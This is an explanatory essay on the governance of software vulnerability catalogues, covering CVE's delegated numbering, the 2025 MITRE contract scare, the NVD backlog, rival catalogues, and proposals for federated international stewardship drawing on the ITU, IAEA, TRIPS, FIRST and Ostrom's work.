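Organisations around the world have been agreeing on names for flaws that are already public since 1999. This is much easier than agreeing on which secrets to keep, as an international committee of cryptographers would have to do. If coordination without a single authority failed even for naming public flaws, it would be unlikely to work for anything more sensitive.

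### How CVE divides up the numbering

Before 1999, each security company named flaws in its own way. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025), written for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, repeats an example from 1991, when a flaw let outsiders into shared files. The flaw appeared as "nfs-guess" in one database, as "NFS file handle guessing check" in a scanning program, and in a CERT advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Somebody had to read all three descriptions to learn that they concerned the same flaw. Ten catalogues that each use their own names need 45 translation tables, one for every pair. If each flaw has a shared number, each catalogue only has to match its own entries to those numbers.

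The CVE programme gives each flaw its number. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, operates the programme under a contract with CISA. For much of the programme's history, MITRE decided which flaws got a record, but as the catalogue grew from dozens of flaws to tens of thousands, it handed most of this work to CVE Numbering Authorities. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) puts their number at more than 530. Most are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. Bodies called Roots recruit and supervise the authorities in a region or industry, and CISA and MITRE are at the top of the hierarchy. Flaws that no other authority covers go to an authority of last resort.

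Dividing the work this way can still produce duplicates. Heartbleed, which two teams found separately, received two CVE numbers, and the programme had to withdraw one. AI companies could cause many more duplicates, so the CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for them in advance. Selected companies may number the flaws their models find, unless the product's supplier does its own numbering. Other suppliers get 72 hours to choose a different authority before the AI company may publish a record.

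Those rules work less well when nobody maintains the software. At a CVE Program forum in July, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the CVE number (CVE Program, 2026). In August, the programme's board decided to have a small group re-examine scope, duplicates and credit (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

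The catalogue also leaves out some flaws on purpose. *Policy Pulse* quotes CISA's August guidance that CVE "is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities". If one company has set up its website or login system badly, the mistake usually gets no CVE number, although an intruder can use it. This is reasonable, since other organisations don't need a name for a mistake that only one company has made, but CVE counts therefore understate how much there is to repair.

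### The April 2025 funding scare

Hundreds of organisations issue CVE numbers, but the programme relies solely on CISA for funding and on MITRE to run its website and database. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day, and CISA extended it that night. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension lasted 11 months, to March 2026.

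A shutdown would not have erased existing numbers, and VulnCheck, a numbering authority, had reserved 1,000 new ones so it could keep issuing them. But there would have been no agreed place to publish new records. MITRE would presumably also have stopped numbering flaws that no other authority covers, including many in small open-source projects.

Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that, a few hours before CISA announced the extension, several CVE board members revealed their plan for a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme from the government. They had formed it the previous August. The foundation would have kept a single catalogue but changed who ran it.

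Luxembourg's computer incident response centre offered a bigger change with its system, GCVE. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes how GCVE lets independent organisations issue numbers without getting them from a central authority. Existing CVE numbers carry over with a new prefix, so CVE-2014-0160 becomes GCVE-0-2014-0160. GCVE could have kept numbering going if MITRE had stopped. However, it also allows a second number for a flaw that CVE already covers, and there is no central authority to withdraw the duplicate.

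The EU agency ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database the following month. A 2022 EU law had already required the database, though people often describe it as a response to the scare. It adds its own information to CVE records and depends on CVE's numbers, so it would not have replaced CVE.

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated their contract to remove the approaching expiry date. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports from unnamed sources that the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. That makes another accident less likely, but one government still funds the whole programme.

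Other governments also have little say. The board's membership list in August included three people from CISA and one from NIST, but no representative of a foreign government, and the board can only advise MITRE. ENISA has gained more influence through the numbering system. It became a Root in November 2025 and now wants the same top-level status as CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of the numbering authorities are European. Two members of Congress proposed a 15-member board with rotating seats for foreign governments, among others, but a House committee blocked a vote on the proposal. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik welcomed putting CVE into law but worried that detailed rules would make it harder to adapt to AI.

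Leiserson and colleagues would go further and hand the catalogue to a new international body, the Global Vulnerability Catalog. Governments, software makers, researchers and users would share control of its board. It would issue numbers and keep basic records, while national or regional programmes would translate the records, warn of local attacks and coordinate disclosure. This division is sensible because everyone benefits from using the same numbers, but users need advice in their own language.

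Funding it would be harder. A company that contributes subsidises its competitors, and a large corporate donor might expect lenient treatment of flaws in its products. Leiserson and colleagues therefore want most of the money to come from several governments and from charities. Those governments already get the catalogue free, so they would pay only if they thought a seat on the board was worth the money.

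### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE record often omits how severe the flaw is or exactly which versions of a product contain it. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds these details, and many companies' scanning tools depend on them. In February 2024 NIST's contract for the analysts who add the details lapsed, and the work almost stopped. CISA, which had paid about half the database's costs the year before, had not renewed its support.

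The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST promised to clear its backlog of unprocessed flaws by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The inspectors expect more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026, or at least 5,000 a month, so the backlog would not shrink even if NIST matched its best month all year. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would add details only to flaws that meet certain criteria.

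Analysts spend most of their time naming the affected products. NIST alone maintains the dictionary of product names, and outsiders have to email their additions to an analyst, who enters them by hand. This centralised process became a bottleneck as the number of flaws grew. CVE, which also assigns standard names, delegated the work to hundreds of organisations and kept up with the same growth.

An alternative called a package URL, which needs no dictionary, builds a product's name from the place where people download it. Version 4.2 of the Python package Django is "pkg:pypi/django@4.2", and anyone can work that out without asking NIST. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended this approach at the July forum. It suits open-source packages better than products such as hospital scanners, which people don't download from a public site.

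On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) says the questions include whether flaw identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* adds that the agency is building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help fill in records. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson and colleagues, responds with proposals to restructure the whole CVE system, since better software at NIST would not fix incomplete records at their source.

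In September, CISA published a plan to improve CVE records. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not deal with software identifiers. CISA had also not released the baseline figures that outsiders need to tell whether the records improve.

### Whether extra catalogues helped

The trouble at NIST also showed the limits of a second catalogue as a backup. In May 2024 CISA began adding severity scores and other details to CVE records through a programme called Vulnrichment. Users could take the data directly from CISA, but NIST did not bring it into its own database until March 2025, because its software could not show that another agency had done the work. During those ten months, the many tools that read only NIST's database got little benefit from CISA's additions.

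The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General criticises NIST and CISA for duplicating at least 21,000 tasks at a cost of about $200,000. That is less than $10 a task, which seems cheap for a backup. A more serious weakness was that the two programmes were not independent, since they used the same contractor and both started from CVE records. CISA also stopped naming affected products in December 2024, partly because it took so long, which left NIST as the only government source of that information.

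Several catalogues will also disagree on scores. The inspectors had their own security specialists score 69 flaws twice, with a different person each time, and the two scores matched for only eight flaws (12%). The test was strict because all eight parts of a score had to match. If two people agreed on each part 77% of the time, independently of the other parts, they would match on all eight only about 12% of the time. Many of the disagreements may have been small, but a company that takes scores from two catalogues should still expect them to differ.

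Disagreement between catalogues can be useful when one assessment is wrong. In June 2026 Citrix said a flaw in its NetScaler equipment could cause erratic behaviour or a crash. Six weeks later the security firm watchTowr showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run their own code without logging in, and CISA soon added it to a list of flaws under attack. An analyst at NIST working from Citrix's notice would probably have repeated the mistake. The correction came from a firm that had examined the product itself, so a second catalogue adds most when it has its own evidence.

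Extra catalogues have so far brought some resilience and some conflict. The conflict is manageable as long as every catalogue uses the same CVE number for a flaw, because users can see that two different scores concern the same flaw. GCVE could remove that common reference. Leiserson and colleagues fear a return to the confusion of the 1990s. This is still a prediction, because nobody seems to have counted how many flaws now have competing numbers.

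### The Eclipse Foundation's proposal

The Eclipse Foundation wants to apply a similar structure to the more sensitive work of handling unfixed flaws. It proposed this in July 2026, soon after an American export order cut foreign defenders off from Anthropic's strongest models. It supports pooling repair work but objects to putting the pool under one country's law. It also opposes a rival European pool, because splitting the information by country would help attackers.

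Its alternative is "federated stewardship", in which independent bodies follow common disclosure practices and exchange data. They would commit, first, that no single organisation would own the collection of flaws. Second, defenders everywhere would have a binding right to AI security tools that no national order could switch off. Third, several governments would jointly oversee the custody of embargoed flaws on neutral ground.

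Neutral ground for reports of flaws could mean a non-profit or an international organisation created by treaty. A non-profit in Brussels would be subject to Belgian and EU law, much as a body in the United States is subject to American law. A treaty organisation usually has legal immunity, so the host country's courts and police can't demand its files. Only the treaty organisation would put the reports outside every country's jurisdiction. Neither would stop a spy service from breaking in or recruiting someone on the staff.

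Joint oversight would also be slow if every government had to approve each decision. If 27 governments each had a 95% chance of approving an urgent warning within a day, the chance that all of them would do so is about 25%. They would do better to agree on rules beforehand and let any member issue a warning under them.

### Radio, nuclear material and medicines

Eclipse supports its proposal with three international arrangements, though it admits that none is perfect. They succeed or fail for different reasons, only some of which apply to software.

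Countries have shared radio frequencies under a treaty since 1906. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) keeps a register of who uses which frequency, and each government licenses its own broadcasters. The ITU can't send inspectors into transmitter sites or fine anyone. When European countries complained in 2024 that signals from Russia were interfering with their satellites, the ITU's board could only call on Russia to stop.

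Most governments follow the rules anyway, because interference is easy to notice, engineers can often trace the source, and a country that ignores its neighbours' frequencies can expect the same in return. Flaw numbers are similar in that anyone can see when two records clash, and both sides lose from the confusion. Secretly using a flaw is different, because the victim may not notice for years and until then has no reason to retaliate. The comparison therefore supports a shared catalogue much better than shared custody of unfixed flaws.

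The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much stronger powers. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, put seals on containers and install cameras. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, though it can't impose penalties itself. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Nuclear inspection works because the material is scarce and measurable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and removing that much from a store leaves a measurable shortfall. Copying a report of a security flaw leaves no shortfall. Inspectors could check who had opened the files in a declared store, but they couldn't establish that a country had no undeclared files. The IAEA's main inspection duties also do not cover the weapons programmes of the five recognised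 nuclear powers. A similar exemption for security flaws would leave out the intelligence agencies with the largest collections.

The third comparison is with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents and other intellectual property. It lets a government authorise a local company to make a patented medicine without the owner's consent, provided the owner is paid. Countries can challenge each other through the organisation's dispute system, although its appeals body has not functioned since 2019. TRIPS does not guarantee a supply of these medicines. A special procedure allows exports to countries without their own factories, but only Rwanda is known to have received medicines through it, from Canada in 2008 and 2009.

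A government can override a patent because the patent explains the invention well enough for a competent manufacturer to make it. A closed AI model runs on its developer's servers, and nobody else can copy it from a published description. A European government could declare that its hospitals had a right to use an American model, but it could not supply the model itself. TRIPS has an exception for a country's essential security interests, and the United States would surely insist on a similar one in any treaty about AI models. That exception would probably cover an order like the one Eclipse wants to prevent. An open-weight model that defenders have already downloaded offers better protection, because no foreign government can switch it off.

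### A federation of response teams

Computer security incident response teams are a closer precedent, and they already handle emergencies every day. Most countries have a national team, and many companies and universities have their own. If a bank in Brazil finds that computers in Estonia are attacking it, Brazil's team can contact Estonia's, which knows the local hosting companies and can call them in Estonian. Brazil's team can't order Estonia's to help, but Estonia's helps because Brazil's will do the same for it.

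Many of these teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which was founded in 1990 after separate teams coordinated badly in response to early internet worms. It now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. Existing members have to sponsor each new team, which gives other teams some reason to trust the newcomer. FIRST also maintains common standards, including the Traffic Light Protocol and the severity scale that the Commerce Department's inspectors tested. It does not keep a central store of unfixed flaws that an attacker could steal.

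The network's usefulness depends on the capacity of each national team. The ITU counted 139 countries with an active national incident response team in 2024, which leaves more than 50 without one. A team with three staff may answer email but have no time to test a flaw or follow up with a vendor. Richer members can train such a team but can't do its work for long, because they lack its local contacts.

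Political disputes can also cut members off from the network. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and in 2022 it suspended its members in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. FIRST is incorporated in the United States, so its experience supports Eclipse's worry about jurisdiction. But many European members would probably have refused to share sensitive warnings with Russian teams wherever FIRST had its office. After a suspension, an unrepaired machine in Russia can still be used to attack a hospital in France, and the French team has lost one way to get it fixed.

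Agreeing on common standards takes a long time. FIRST published version 4.0 of its severity scale in November 2023, more than four years after version 3.1, and the inspectors still used 3.1 for their test. Slow change does little harm to a scoring system that thousands of tools have to support, but it would be a serious problem for rules on AI models, which developers replace every few months.

### When many centres should work

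The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied why some groups manage shared resources well without a central authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems. The groups that lasted had clear limits on who could use the resource and helped to set their own rules. They watched each other, punished a first offence lightly and had easy ways to settle disputes. Larger systems had layers, with local groups inside regional ones.

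In earlier research on American police forces in the 1970s, she and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized departments generally patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but that it often made sense to share crime laboratories and radio dispatch. An area could therefore do best with many police departments and a few shared services. CVE works in much the same way, because the software maker describes its own flaw, which it understands best, and everyone shares one list.

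Catalogues differ from fisheries because reading a record doesn't use it up. The danger is that too few people will pay to maintain the catalogue. Software maintainers' time is more like a fishery. Every finder who sends curl a report uses some of that time, and each has little reason to hold back while others keep sending. When curl's maintainers closed the project to reports for a month, they were protecting a resource that others had overused. Ostrom's work suggests that finders and maintainers should agree on limits, as Anthropic has promised to do before it sends a project large numbers of reports.

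Scott Shackelford, a law professor, applied her ideas to cybersecurity in *Toward Cyberpeace* (2013). He argued that companies, governments and international bodies could each make progress at their own level without waiting for a global treaty. He also recognised that overlapping bodies can leave gaps or hinder each other.

On this reasoning, a federation should succeed when each member has a clear area, someone can settle overlaps, and members can see whether the others keep to the rules. Members must also lose something by leaving, and another member must be able to take over if one fails. CVE meets most of these conditions. A company that stopped using CVE numbers would confuse its customers, and anyone can inspect a published record. But CVE does not fully meet the last condition, because no other organisation was ready to replace MITRE in April 2025. ENISA or Japan's response team could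 regularly run the database for a day as a rehearsal, which would show whether either could take over.

Holding reports of unfixed flaws meets fewer of the conditions, because members can't see who has copied a report or how they have used it. A federation could reduce that problem by sharing less. The national team closest to the vendor or maintainer would hold the technical details, and the other teams would see only a case number, the report date and the date the details were due for publication. If the first team had not contacted the vendor within ten days, the finder could take the report to another. Members would have to trust only one team with the details of each flaw, and all of them could see when that team was late.
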